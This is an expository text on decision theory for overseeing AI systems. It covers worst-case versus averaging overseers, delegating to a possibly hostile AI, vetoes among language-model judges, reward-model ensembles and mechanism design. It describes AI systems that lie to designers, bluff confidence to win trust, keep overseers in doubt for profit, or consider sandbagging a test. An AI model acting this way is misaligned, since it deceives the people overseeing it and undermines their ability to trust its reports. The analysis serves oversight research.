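The regret of a cautious choice is the value an overseer forgoes when the truth is better than the worst case it planned for. In the acceptance example, a maxmin overseer declines everything. If f is really 2%, it forgoes 0.655 per submitted piece. If it can choose a full audit worth a sure 0.3 instead, it forgoes only 0.355 at the same f, so a better fallback reduces the regret. If f is really 1/6, declining forgoes nothing and avoids a loss of 0.81 per piece.

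If f can only be 2% or 1/6, declining is better on average when the probability that f is 1/6 is above about 45%. A maxmin overseer doesn't estimate that probability, so it can't tell whether its caution is worth the lost usefulness. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit gave up reward through caution on almost every pull in safe worlds.

### Delegating to an AI that may be aligned or hostile

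An overseer can also rely on an adviser for some decisions and not others. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who must decide which patients get a risky treatment, with advice from an AI whose goal may be to help or to do harm. The designer doesn't know which goal the AI has, and controls only what patient information it receives.

In the main example, 40% of patients need the treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, but the designer doesn't know how the attribute relates to need. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats any group where the reported share is at least half.

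In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gets +0.4. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

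The designer can reduce the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients, say just under 20%. Only 40% of all patients need treatment, so fewer than half of the other group, which contains over 80% of patients, can need it. The AI can't claim otherwise without exposing itself. It can therefore get only the small group treated, which is worth +0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

| Choice | Most patients a hostile AI can get treated | Best case | Worst case | Optimal if the weight on the worst case is |
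|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 60% | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These are the corner points of the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes where the designer can't improve the best case without making the worst case worse. Moving from distrust to hedge raises the best case by as much as it lowers the worst. Moving from hedge to trust lowers the worst case by 0.2 for each 0.1 gained in the best, because a more even split lets a hostile AI choose between lies. The weight in the last column works like Hurwicz's α. For a designer who maximises expected value, it can be the probability that the AI is misaligned.

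If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, there is no hedge point, and the exchange is one for one all the way to full trust. Partial trust then means limiting the share of cases the AI can influence. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will risk mistreating 10%, the AI should be able to single out at most 10%, as one group or several smaller ones. It can't get the other 90% treated, because a report that most of them need treatment would contradict the designer's knowledge that only 30% of all patients do.

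Trusting the AI risks less when the designer partly knows what the attribute can reveal. Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer picks an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never lower the chance of needing it below 16%. The designer then gets +0.17 at best and −0.11 at worst. If the designer can choose such limits freely, it gains from using the AI until the weight on the worst case reaches 71%, instead of 50%.

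Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI knows the truth and is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and that the designer decides only once and knows exactly how many patients need treatment. They leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work. An evaluator, by contrast, may make mistakes without being hostile, and the overseer usually has a record of its test results but doesn't know exactly how much of the work is good. In the acceptance example, the loss from a mistake is also a hundred times the gain from a success.

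The test record greatly reduces the worst-case loss. Suppose the overseer lets an untested adviser choose 5% of submitted pieces to accept. This is worth +0.05 if those pieces are all good and −5 if they are all bad, so the overseer should allow it only if its weight on the worst case is below 1/101. If the overseer instead relies on the tested evaluator for a random 5% of pieces, the value lies between −0.041 and +0.043, because the evaluator's f is at most 1/6.

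An overseer that would otherwise audit everything can use a similar limit. If it only needs to break even in the worst case, it can rely on the evaluator for a random 27% of pieces and audit the rest. This lowers its worst case from 0.3 to 0 and raises its best case from 0.3 to 0.45.

### Vetoes among language-model judges

How much good work a strict panel loses depends on whether its members reject the same pieces. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge whether each item of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid items but typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

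The best voting rule that Jain and colleagues found rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It passed 95.5% of valid items and 69.1% of invalid ones, while a majority vote passed 80.8% of invalid ones. They also report that the judges unanimously accepted about 58% of valid items and 26% of invalid ones (29% according to a figure caption), which is roughly what would pass if one judge could veto an item.

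In this table, 90% of the work is good, as in the acceptance example, but accepting a bad piece loses 5, 10 or 15 instead of 100. The values in the majority row are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that the majority passes every valid item.

| Rule | Valid items passed | Invalid items passed | Value, loss of 5 | Value, loss of 10 | Value, loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | up to 100% | 80.8% | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
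| Four judges can veto | 95.5% | 69.1% | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| One judge can veto | 58% | 26% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Four vetoes beat the majority at all three losses. A single veto discards 42% of the valid feedback, which is too much when the loss is 5 but worth it when the loss is 10. At a loss of 100, every rule in the table has a negative value, so the overseer should decline everything.

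If each judge had independently passed 96% of valid items, all 14 would have passed the same 56%, close to the actual 58%. Their wrongful rejections therefore seem to have overlapped very little, although unreadable verdicts may have lowered the 58%. But all 14 caught the same 2% of invalid items, which would almost never happen if judges with such low catch rates worked independently. So the panel combined shared false passes with scattered wrongful rejections, which is close to the worst combination for a strict rule.

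The four-veto rule was meant to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid, not to decide which items to accept. Its largest error in estimating that share was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. Choosing four as the number of vetoes required human labels, and an overseer with a different purpose would need to choose the number again. A statistical correction for each judge's error rates, based on human-checked feedback from five models, reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

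Missing verdicts can also make a panel reject good work. At first, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable. A missing verdict counts as a rejection under a rule that requires ten approvals to accept work, but has no effect under one that requires four rejections to reject it.

### Using the lowest score to choose or train

Reward models give scores instead of votes, so a developer with several of them can rank responses by their mean score or their lowest. Suppose five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all give another response 3. The first response ranks higher by mean score because of one stray high score, while the second ranks higher by lowest score. If the first response's scores were 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, it would still rank below the second by lowest score, because of one stray low score.

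The minimum did well in an experiment even when many training labels were wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on preferences from a larger model, which they treated as the truth, then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With accurate labels, the mean and the minimum of five models both chose responses that scored up to about 30% higher than those a single model chose. When the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters, the mean eventually chose worse responses as the number of candidates grew, but the minimum did not. However, they warned that the minimum can sometimes reduce performance. A milder rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, also worked well across a range of settings.

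Experiments with human preference data gave a less favourable result. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models in three sizes. This table covers groups whose models were pretrained separately. Each group selected the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The percentages are how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the original language model.

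| Task | Size of each reward model | One model | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

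The minimum always beat a single model, but it beat the mean only for the smallest models on summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores varied more in that case. With the largest models on assistant replies, the minimum's gain over a single model was only about a third of the mean's. The two studies used different data and methods, but both are consistent with the minimum helping when individual scores are noisy and passing over good responses when the scores are more accurate.

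Taking the minimum score across several reward models can't correct a bias that they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether training used one reward model or the mean of five. A summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors but is less useful.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to the language models themselves. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. The paper's version of DPO, called PEPO, divides the data into parts and trains one model on each. It then gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and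 rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

As training continued, win rates under ordinary DPO rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once it had enough models. At its best, PEPO beat the starting model on 76.1% of prompts for one Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. Two other cautious methods reached 70.7% and 69.7% on Llama, and 82.8% and 72.4% on Mistral. None of these comparisons tested averaging the same models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from taking the minimum.

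In experiments with the two 7-billion-parameter models, using more than two models reduced performance because each had less data to learn from. Sampling exactly from the minimum of the models' probabilities could also reject a very large share of draws. For example, if one model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.1 for each. The sampler then keeps only one draw in five and is equally likely to choose either response.

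Barla and colleagues therefore tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Their proof requires a multiple of √(L − 1) for L models, or about 1.4 for three models, but 0.1 worked better in practice.

### Setting caution by stakes and reversibility

An overseer can adjust its caution to the harm a mistake would do by changing the number of vetoes needed to reject a piece of work, the size of a disagreement penalty or the share of cases an adviser can influence. A company should use a stricter rule for payment software than for spelling corrections, for example. With the 14 judges and 90% of the work good, requiring four vetoes is better than requiring one if accepting a bad piece loses less than about 8. Requiring one is better if the loss is between about 8 and 20, and the overseer should decline everything if it is higher.

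Sorting work by stakes can reduce the usefulness lost to caution without any new evidence about the evaluator. Suppose half of the pieces in the acceptance example would each cause a loss of 10 if bad and the other half a loss of 190, keeping the average loss at 100. A maxmin overseer that treats all the pieces alike declines everything. If it sorts them, it can accept the low-stakes pieces that pass, with a worst-case value of 0.69 each, and decline the rest. This guarantees an average of 0.34 per piece, provided that f is at most 1/6 for the low-stakes pieces too.

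The overseer should also avoid adding several safety margins for the same worry. With s = 2 and a loss of 100, it needs 22 clean catches before accepting. If it doubles the loss as a precaution and switches to the 95% binomial bound, it needs 69.

Undoing some mistakes before they do harm lowers the overseer's average loss from accepting bad work. At f = 1/6, accepting passed work breaks even when the average loss from a bad piece is about 51. An overseer facing a loss of 100 could accept if it caught and reversed at least 49% of its bad acceptances in time, or just over 51% if each reversal carried a loss of 5. It has to measure this percentage on bad pieces that the evaluator passed, since later monitoring may miss the same flaws the evaluator missed.

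The overseer can also learn from its mistakes if they are reversible, and it can still learn by auditing if they are not. Suppose f is really 0 and the overseer has seen ten catches. If it declines everything, it loses 0.855 per piece indefinitely. If it instead audits everything and compares the results with the evaluator's verdicts, then with s = 2 it needs 25 more catches before accepting becomes better than auditing in the worst case. That takes about 250 pieces if one in ten is bad, and leaves the overseer about 139 worse off than if it had trusted the evaluator from the start. After that, it loses nothing more by being cautious, as long as the system and the kinds of mistakes it makes stay the same.

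When a mistake could do irreparable damage, the average value per piece of work is a poor guide, because later gains can't make up for the loss. Small risks also add up over many pieces, as they did in the exploding bandit. The overseer should therefore limit the total risk from this kind of work and audit or decline whatever would exceed that limit, even if most of the rejected pieces are good.

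## How ambiguity-averse decision makers lose to those who design the terms

Someone who sets the terms of a deal and knows that the other side follows the maxmin rule can capture value that the other side gives up through caution. Economists study such cases in mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for people who have private information. A standard example is a seller who doesn't know how much each buyer would pay. If the buyers are precise Bayesians whose values are unrelated, even the best auction for the seller leaves all but the lowest-value participants with some surplus, which is what the good is worth to them minus what they pay. If the buyers follow the maxmin rule, the seller can take more of that surplus, sometimes nearly all of it.

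### A falling price

Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, give a small example of the weakness that the seller uses. A buyer may receive an offer that would leave them a surplus of 10. If they refuse it, they may receive a lower price, with a surplus of 15. Their set contains two distributions:

| | No offer | First offer, but no second | First offer, then a second |
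|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Distribution 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before any offer arrives, a plan to accept the first one is worth at least 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, and a plan to wait for the second is worth 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, so the buyer plans to wait. When the first offer arrives, accepting it is worth 10 for certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a second offer is now 91% under Distribution 1 and 50% under Distribution 2. Waiting may therefore be worth only 0.50 × 15 = 7.5, so the buyer accepts. An evaluator's reports caused the same kind of reversal under dilation.

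Bose and Daripa's auction uses this weakness round after round. An ordinary Dutch auction starts at a high price and lowers it until someone buys. In their modified version, with two buyers:

1. The seller announces a list of falling prices and commits to it.
2. In each round, the seller approaches the buyers one at a time, secretly and in random order, and offers the good at that round's price.
3. A buyer who accepts gets the good immediately. If both refuse, the seller moves to the next price.

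Each buyer has an ε-contaminated set, with one main distribution for the rival's value and an unrestricted share ε. In the worst case, that share means the rival will buy before the next offer. For a buyer who values the good at v, with H as the chance under the main distribution of still getting it next round:

value of buying now = v − price
value of waiting one round = (1 − ε) × H × (v − next price)

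The seller can make the price steps as small as it likes, so that waiting gains the buyer very little. The buyer still fears at least an ε chance of losing the good, however small the steps are.

In Bose and Daripa's numerical example, ε is 20%, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller's first seven prices run from 0.950 to 0.920. For a buyer with a value of 1, their figures imply:

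| Price offered | Buy now | Wait one round | Wait for 0.920, if the buyer could commit to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

A buyer who could commit to waiting would refuse a price of 0.950, because the 20% fear that the rival will buy counts only once against the whole plan. Without a commitment, the buyer knows that at 0.945 they would compare 0.055 from buying with 0.048 from waiting, and buy. Refusing 0.950 is therefore worth only 0.043, so they buy at once for a gain of 0.050. The fear returns in full after every refusal, because the updated set still includes a distribution under which the rival is about to buy. Looking ahead protected the maxmin rule against Elga's two bets, but here it leads the buyer to accept the higher price.

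A Bayesian with ε = 0 would value waiting one round at 0.054 and refuse the first price. Against maxmin buyers, the seller can keep adding lower prices to the list, and no buyer keeps a surplus of more than 0.05. Reaching buyers with values as low as 0.05 takes about 560 prices. In the best one-shot auction against the same buyers, a buyer whose value is 1 would keep about 0.32.

The result holds for any positive ε, provided the steps are small enough, and the seller needs only a lower bound on ε. But the seller can't take the full surplus if the set contains only finitely many distributions, because a buyer's worst-case chance of losing the good then no longer stays high as the steps shrink. The result also fails if the seller makes each offer to both buyers at the same time and picks a winner at random when both accept. Accepting is then no longer a sure gain, so it loses its advantage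 over waiting.

### Ambiguity made by the designer

Bose and Daripa's buyers are unsure about each other from the start. In *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, Bose and Renou (2011) showed that a designer can also create ambiguity for people who begin with a single, precise distribution, and then exploit it.

They explain the idea with an urn of ninety balls. Suppose sixty are red and thirty are black. Bet A pays 2 on red and 1 on black, and bet B pays 3 on red and 0 on black. Their expected values are 1.67 and 2, so a maxmin chooser prefers B. Suppose also that each ball carries a letter. Either all the red balls carry X and all the black balls carry Y, or the reverse. The chooser has no probabilities for these two codes and sees the drawn ball's letter before betting.

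Whichever letter appears, the ball is certainly red under one code and certainly black under the other. The worst case is now 1 for bet A and 0 for bet B, so the chooser takes A and gives up a third of a unit on average. The letter has the same effect as the evaluator that might reverse its reports, but someone designed the letter to cause dilation.

In the full mechanism, people first report their private information to the designer. The designer scrambles these reports with one of several codes, without disclosing which, and sends each person a message about the others. Everyone then reports again, and only the second reports affect the outcome. If people start with one distribution, the designer can give them any finite set of beliefs, as long as their original distribution is a weighted average of the beliefs in that set, with every weight positive.

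A seller can use buyers' ambiguity aversion to take the whole surplus. Suppose each of two buyers values a unit at either 1 or 2, and producing x units costs the seller x²/2. The efficient output is one unit if both values are 1 and two units otherwise, all going to the buyer with the higher value, or split equally if they tie. The seller applies this rule to the values the buyers report and charges each buyer their reported value per unit. A buyer with a value of 2 who claims 1 gains 0.5 if the other buyer also reports 1, and nothing if the other reports 2, so a Bayesian would lie. After a scrambled message, a maxmin buyer considers it possible that the other is certain to report 2, so lying is worth 0 in the worst case, the same as honesty. A tiny discount for anyone who reports 2 would then make honesty strictly better.

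The chooser in the urn example could avoid this loss in several ways. A chooser who thought the two codes equally likely would learn nothing from the letter and still pick B, as would one who committed to B beforehand or threw the letter away unread. Maximum-likelihood updating also works here, because each letter is more probable under the code in which it means red. It would fail if there were equal numbers of red and black balls, because each letter would then be equally probable under both codes. Enlarging the set of priors to make it rectangular restores consistency but doesn't help, because the chooser then prefers A from the start.

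### Hiding which rule applies

A seller can also profit from ambiguity in a single step, without relying on how the buyer updates. *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2012) considers one buyer who values a good at 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the rules are unambiguous, the seller cannot do better than charging 4, which earns 2 on average.

Instead, the seller commits to one of two rules, for example by depositing it with a third party, and tells the buyer only that it has chosen one of them:

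| Value the buyer reports | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sale | Sale at 1 |
| 2 | Sale at 1 | No sale |
| 4 | Sale at 4 | Sale at 4 |

A buyer with a value of 4 would like to report 1 or 2 and pay only 1. But each of those reports leads to no sale under one of the rules, so its worst case is 0. An honest report is also worth 0, and if the buyer is honest, the seller earns 2.25 under either rule. The two rules have to earn the seller the same amount, because otherwise the buyer could work out that the seller had chosen the more profitable one.

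As in the previous case, the buyer is only indifferent, but lowering the top price to 3.99 would make honesty strictly better and cost the seller almost nothing.

The buyer can defeat the scheme by tossing a coin to choose between reporting 1 and reporting 2. Under both rules, this gets them the good half the time for an average payment of 0.5, which is worth 1.5. This works only if the buyer is bound by the result. Otherwise, once the coin lands, each of the two reports again has a worst case of 0, and with a top price of 3.99 the buyer would ignore the result and report 4. Di Tillio and colleagues therefore have the seller require the buyer to report directly, which rules out using a machine to pick the message.

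The advantage of hiding the rule grows with the number of values the buyer might have. With two possible values, the seller gains nothing by hiding it, and with a continuous range of values, the seller can take everything. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a seller may therefore want to ask for irrelevant private information, just to increase the number of possible reports.

### What the designer relies on

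In all three schemes, the seller takes the buyers' surplus without removing their outside option. Buyers can refuse to take part, but refusing is worth 0, so the seller only has to leave them a payoff of 0. If the buyer who values the good at 4 could get it elsewhere for 3, the seller would have to leave them at least 1.

The designer's own commitment does matter. Di Tillio and colleagues' seller gains by committing to a rule before it hears the report, while the buyer commits to nothing. If the seller could choose its rule afterwards, it would apply Rule 2 to a report of 1, because Rule 2 would earn it 1 and Rule 1 would earn it nothing. A buyer who foresaw this would always report 1 and get the good for 1.

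The designer also has to be right about how the other side decides. If the buyer in the same example is a Bayesian who thinks the two rules equally likely, a buyer with a value of 4 expects a payoff of 1.5 from falsely reporting 1 or 2. If these buyers report 1 and 2 equally often, the seller's average revenue falls from 2.25 to 0.5, less than the 2 it would have averaged by asking for 4. Small departures from maxmin matter less. Bose and Renou extend most of their results to variational preferences and to rules that give some weight to the best case, and Di Tillio and colleagues give an example using the smooth model.

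These results are theoretical, and none of the three papers tests a scheme on real buyers. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that auctions with secret reserve prices may work this way, but acknowledge that such auctions also make sense with ordinary Bayesian bidders.

### When caution helps

Bose and Renou's urn comes from an example with two players, in which the same manufactured ambiguity can benefit both. We can think of them as two people who each report whether their need for something is urgent. With probability 1/3 it is, and that person says so and gets 2 whatever the other does. Someone without an urgent need gets:

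| | Other says "not urgent" | Other says "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Says "not urgent" | 2 | 1 |
| Says "urgent" | 3 | 0 |

If everyone else is honest, a person without an urgent need gets 2 by falsely claiming one and 1.67 by being honest, so honesty can't last. In the symmetric equilibrium, people without an urgent need lie a quarter of the time and average 1.5. With the scrambled messages, everyone is honest and people without an urgent need average 1.67, while those with one still get 2. The caution that made the lone chooser worse off now keeps both players from exaggerating.

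Bargaining offers a similar benefit without any manufactured ambiguity. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that a buyer and a seller with private values trade whenever they should, unless an outsider subsidises it. Each side has too much to gain by misstating its value to get a better price. Wolitzky (2015), in *Mechanism Design with Maxmin Agents*, found that this is sometimes possible if both sides follow maxmin and know little about each other beyond the average. With costs and values between 0 and 1, an average cost c and an average value v, the condition is:

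c × ln(1/c) / (1 − c) + (1 − v) × ln(1/(1 − v)) / v ≥ 1

For averages of 0.3 and 0.7, the left side is 1.03, so efficient trade is possible. For 0.25 and 0.75, it is 0.92, and efficient trade is again impossible because both traders are so confident of trading that they would misstate their values.

The scheme works because a maxmin buyer fears that understating their value will lose them a good trade. Suppose the average cost is 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.8. In the worst case, the cost is either 0 or exactly the value the buyer reports, and the latter leaves no gain to share. For the average to be 0.4, the cost must be 0 with probability 1/2 if the buyer is honest, but only 1/3 if they report 0.6. A Bayesian who slightly understated their value would lose only trades that were barely worth making.

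More ambiguity can make agreement harder. If both sides are certain that trade is worthwhile, a single price can produce efficient trade, but adding a less favourable distribution to their sets of beliefs can make it impossible. Luciano de Castro and Nicholas Yannelis found that completely unrestricted beliefs always allow efficient trade. Each side is then sure that it won't trade, so it has no reason to lie.

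Imprecision can also protect people from schemes that depend on exact beliefs. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can take the full surplus from Bayesian buyers whose values are correlated. Suppose a buyer with a low value puts the chance that the rival has a high value at 40%, and a buyer with a high value puts it at 80%. The seller makes anyone who claims a low value take a side bet that loses 6 if the rival's value is high and wins 4 if it is low. The bet is worth 0 to an honest low-value buyer and −4 to a high-value buyer who lies, so the seller can charge everyone their full value. But if the honest buyer knows only that the chance is between 35% and 45%, the bet could be worth as little as −0.5, and a maxmin buyer will refuse it unless the seller gives up some surplus. If the two buyers' ranges overlap, no side bet can be fair to one and unfavourable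 to the other under every distribution.

Giuseppe Lopomo, Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon studied people who compare options by maximality. According to Wolitzky, they found that the seller's power depends on what such people do when no option is better under every distribution. If the seller needs honesty to be best under every distribution, that requirement is often as demanding as making honesty best whatever the others' values turn out to be, although the seller can sometimes still take everything. If people are honest whenever no lie is better under every distribution, the seller can almost always take everything. Bose and Renou similarly find that ambiguity created by the designer gains the designer nothing under the stricter requirement.

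Ambiguity aversion therefore makes people exploitable when a designer can predict which option they will treat as safe and can set its price once their other plans look too risky. It protects them when the designer can't count on them to go along, or when the scheme requires them to accept a bet whose value they don't know. When caution only makes people more honest, as in Wolitzky's bargaining model, they can share the gain because there is no seller to take it. A cautious party facing a seller can keep more by committing to a plan before the offers begin, letting a coin toss it can't overrule decide, or declining to read messages whose code it doesn't know.

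## A worst-case overseer facing a strategic AI system

The sellers in those schemes profit because they write the terms. An AI system usually can't do that, but it may influence the evidence the overseer relies on. That influence can be enough for the system to benefit if the overseer's caution is predictable.

Here, a system is strategic if it behaves as though it chose its actions for their results. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that this doesn't require consciousness or desires. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars had neither, yet it switched to a cleaner mode during emissions tests. They also describe a test in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers because documentation said a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It then concluded this was probably a test of its ethics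 and answered correctly.

### What a predictable pessimist can lose

A maxmin overseer's set is correct if it contains the true f, including any change in f that the overseer's own policy causes. With a correct set, the overseer never averages less than its guarantee, which is the lower expectation of the option it chooses. The most another party can do is keep the overseer at that option while a different one is worth more.

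The regret of the maxmin choice is the difference in value, at the true f, between that choice and the best one available. An overseer can have this regret even when no one is at fault. Its caution becomes exploitable pessimism when another party can predict the caution, influence whether it continues, and gain if it does.

In the acceptance example, suppose a system can settle the overseer's doubts about the evaluator or leave them in place. The overseer declines whenever it is in doubt. What it loses depends on what the system gains from:

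| The system gains from | What it does | f if the overseer accepted | Overseer gets | Overseer could have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's losses | Does as much harm as it can | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance of its work | Settles the doubt | 2% | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Refusal of its work | Leaves the doubt | 2% | 0 | 0.655 |

Only a system that gains from refusal creates a gap between the worst case and what the overseer should expect. When the system's aims are the opposite of the overseer's, the worst case is an accurate forecast and declining is correct. Such a game is called constant-sum, and the most a player can guarantee itself is also the most it can expect against a competent opponent. This amount is the game's value. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that other games, called general-sum, have no such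 value. The hostile AI that Fudenberg and Liang model has exactly opposite aims, so their worst case describes it well. When a system merely gains from refusal, the overseer's loss of 0.655 is a side effect.

Such a preference could arise for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer might sell the full audit that its customers fall back on, and earn more from auditing a piece of work than from producing it.

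### One miss after twenty-two catches

Suppose the overseer uses Walley's model with s = 2, and the evaluator catches 22 known bad pieces in a row and then misses one.

| Record | Highest mean f | Worst-case value | Value under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 catches | 2/24 | +0.02 | +0.44 |
| The same, then one miss | 3/25 | −0.35 | +0.055 |
| The same, then 10 catches | 3/35 | −0.002 | +0.28 |
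| The same, then an 11th catch | 3/36 | +0.02 | +0.30 |

The maxmin overseer accepts at first, declines after the miss, and needs 11 further catches before it accepts again. An overseer with a uniform prior accepts throughout. If the true f is 2%, which is compatible with all these records, each refusal forgoes 0.655. If the maxmin overseer obtains one test piece for every ten pieces submitted, it would decline 110 pieces and forgo about 72 in total. An evaluator with this f also has a 20% chance of missing another piece during those 11 tests, and each further miss adds about 12 tests to the number needed.

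The developer might sell the fallback, an audit costing 0.6 per piece. The overseer needs to see 35 catches with no misses before it prefers relying on the evaluator. If the evaluator then misses once, the overseer goes back to audits for 17 more tests. Over the corresponding 170 pieces, the developer would collect 102 in fees, and the overseer would be about 60 worse off than if it had kept trusting the evaluator.

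Recovery also depends on continued testing. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021), an ambiguity-averse experimenter takes the safe option whenever its belief in the risky one falls below a threshold that depends partly on how averse it is. An overseer that learned about the evaluator only from work it accepted would get no new evidence after switching to the safe option, so one miss could permanently end its use of the evaluator.

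A system that gains from refusal therefore only needs the overseer to stay in doubt about the evaluator, not to conclude that it is bad. Misses are a poor way to sustain that doubt in the long run, because the interval for the mean of f narrows to a width of 2/(n + 2) after n tests. After 1,000 tests, misses would have to make up more than 8% of the record to keep a maxmin overseer declining, and at that rate an averaging overseer would be close to declining too. Doubt about unfamiliar work lasts longer, because testing doesn't reduce it.

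### The opposite weakness of an averaging overseer

With s = 2, the highest mean of f is always the mean a uniform prior would give if one of the catches had been a miss, so the two overseers differ by a single test result. A precise Bayesian with a sufficiently pessimistic prior would decline in the same cases as the maxmin overseer, and a system could exploit the predictable caution of either one in the same way.

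Averaging with a more generous prior exposes the overseer to the opposite error, trusting an evaluator that doesn't deserve it. The overseer with a uniform prior accepts after ten clean catches. An evaluator with an f of 1/6 has a 16% chance of producing that record, and the overseer who accepts it then loses 0.81 per submitted piece. The same evaluator has only a 1.8% chance of producing the 22 catches that a maxmin overseer requires. These probabilities hold only if nobody influences the evaluator's results, and a system that gains from acceptance has a reason to make a clean record more likely.

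*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) defends the averaging approach. People routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, because the agents' competence makes up for the difference. When an agent can reach more problems than its principal, the paper treats delegation as an expected-value calculation, which can favour a capable but misaligned agent over a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. This is reasonable if the probabilities are sound, but a strategic system may supply some of the evidence for them.

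### The Confidence Game

Most commercial AI systems earn money when people use them, so their more common incentive is to gain trust they don't deserve. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this incentive in *The Confidence Game*. In each round, a user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a fee, which is less of a burden but risks failure. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees over the whole game. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. She updates a single probability distribution over both by Bayes' rule, and sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

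Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, her own effort costs 5 and the fee is 1. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. She should then delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. If half the tasks are easy, an agent is honest with probability h, and every strategic agent reports high confidence:

chance of success after a high report = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − h) × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − h))

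This is above 60% if h is above 25%. If only 30% of tasks were easy, h would have to be above 68%. If at least 58% were easy, she would delegate after a high report no matter how unlikely honesty was.

In the last round, a user whose belief in the agent is below this boundary never delegates, whatever the agent reports. Above the boundary, there is an equilibrium in which she delegates after a high report and every strategic agent therefore gives one. Blind trust, in which she delegates after any report, can arise when the agent has a very strong reputation for ability but might well be dishonest. In that case even a low report probably comes from an easy task, so she has no reason not to delegate.

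Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round of the two-round game. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, so a strategic agent could bluff without damaging its reputation.

How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how one failure would affect the user's trust. Against a user who delegates only after high reports, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always reports high confidence. If a failure would end the user's trust, the agent still always reports high confidence if it values the present fee enough, but not otherwise. With a 20% chance of success on hard tasks, it must value that fee at more than 80% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, and more often when the user trusts it more. Strategic agents sometimes under-report too, but only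 if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

A maxmin user would be warier. Suppose half the tasks are easy and her set allows h to be anywhere from 10% to 60%. She refuses to delegate because, if h is 10%, a high report means only a 57% chance of success. If h is 60%, the chance is 70%, and she forgoes an expected gain of 1 on every high report. The agent earns nothing when she refuses, so it doesn't benefit from her caution and has no reason to prolong her doubts.

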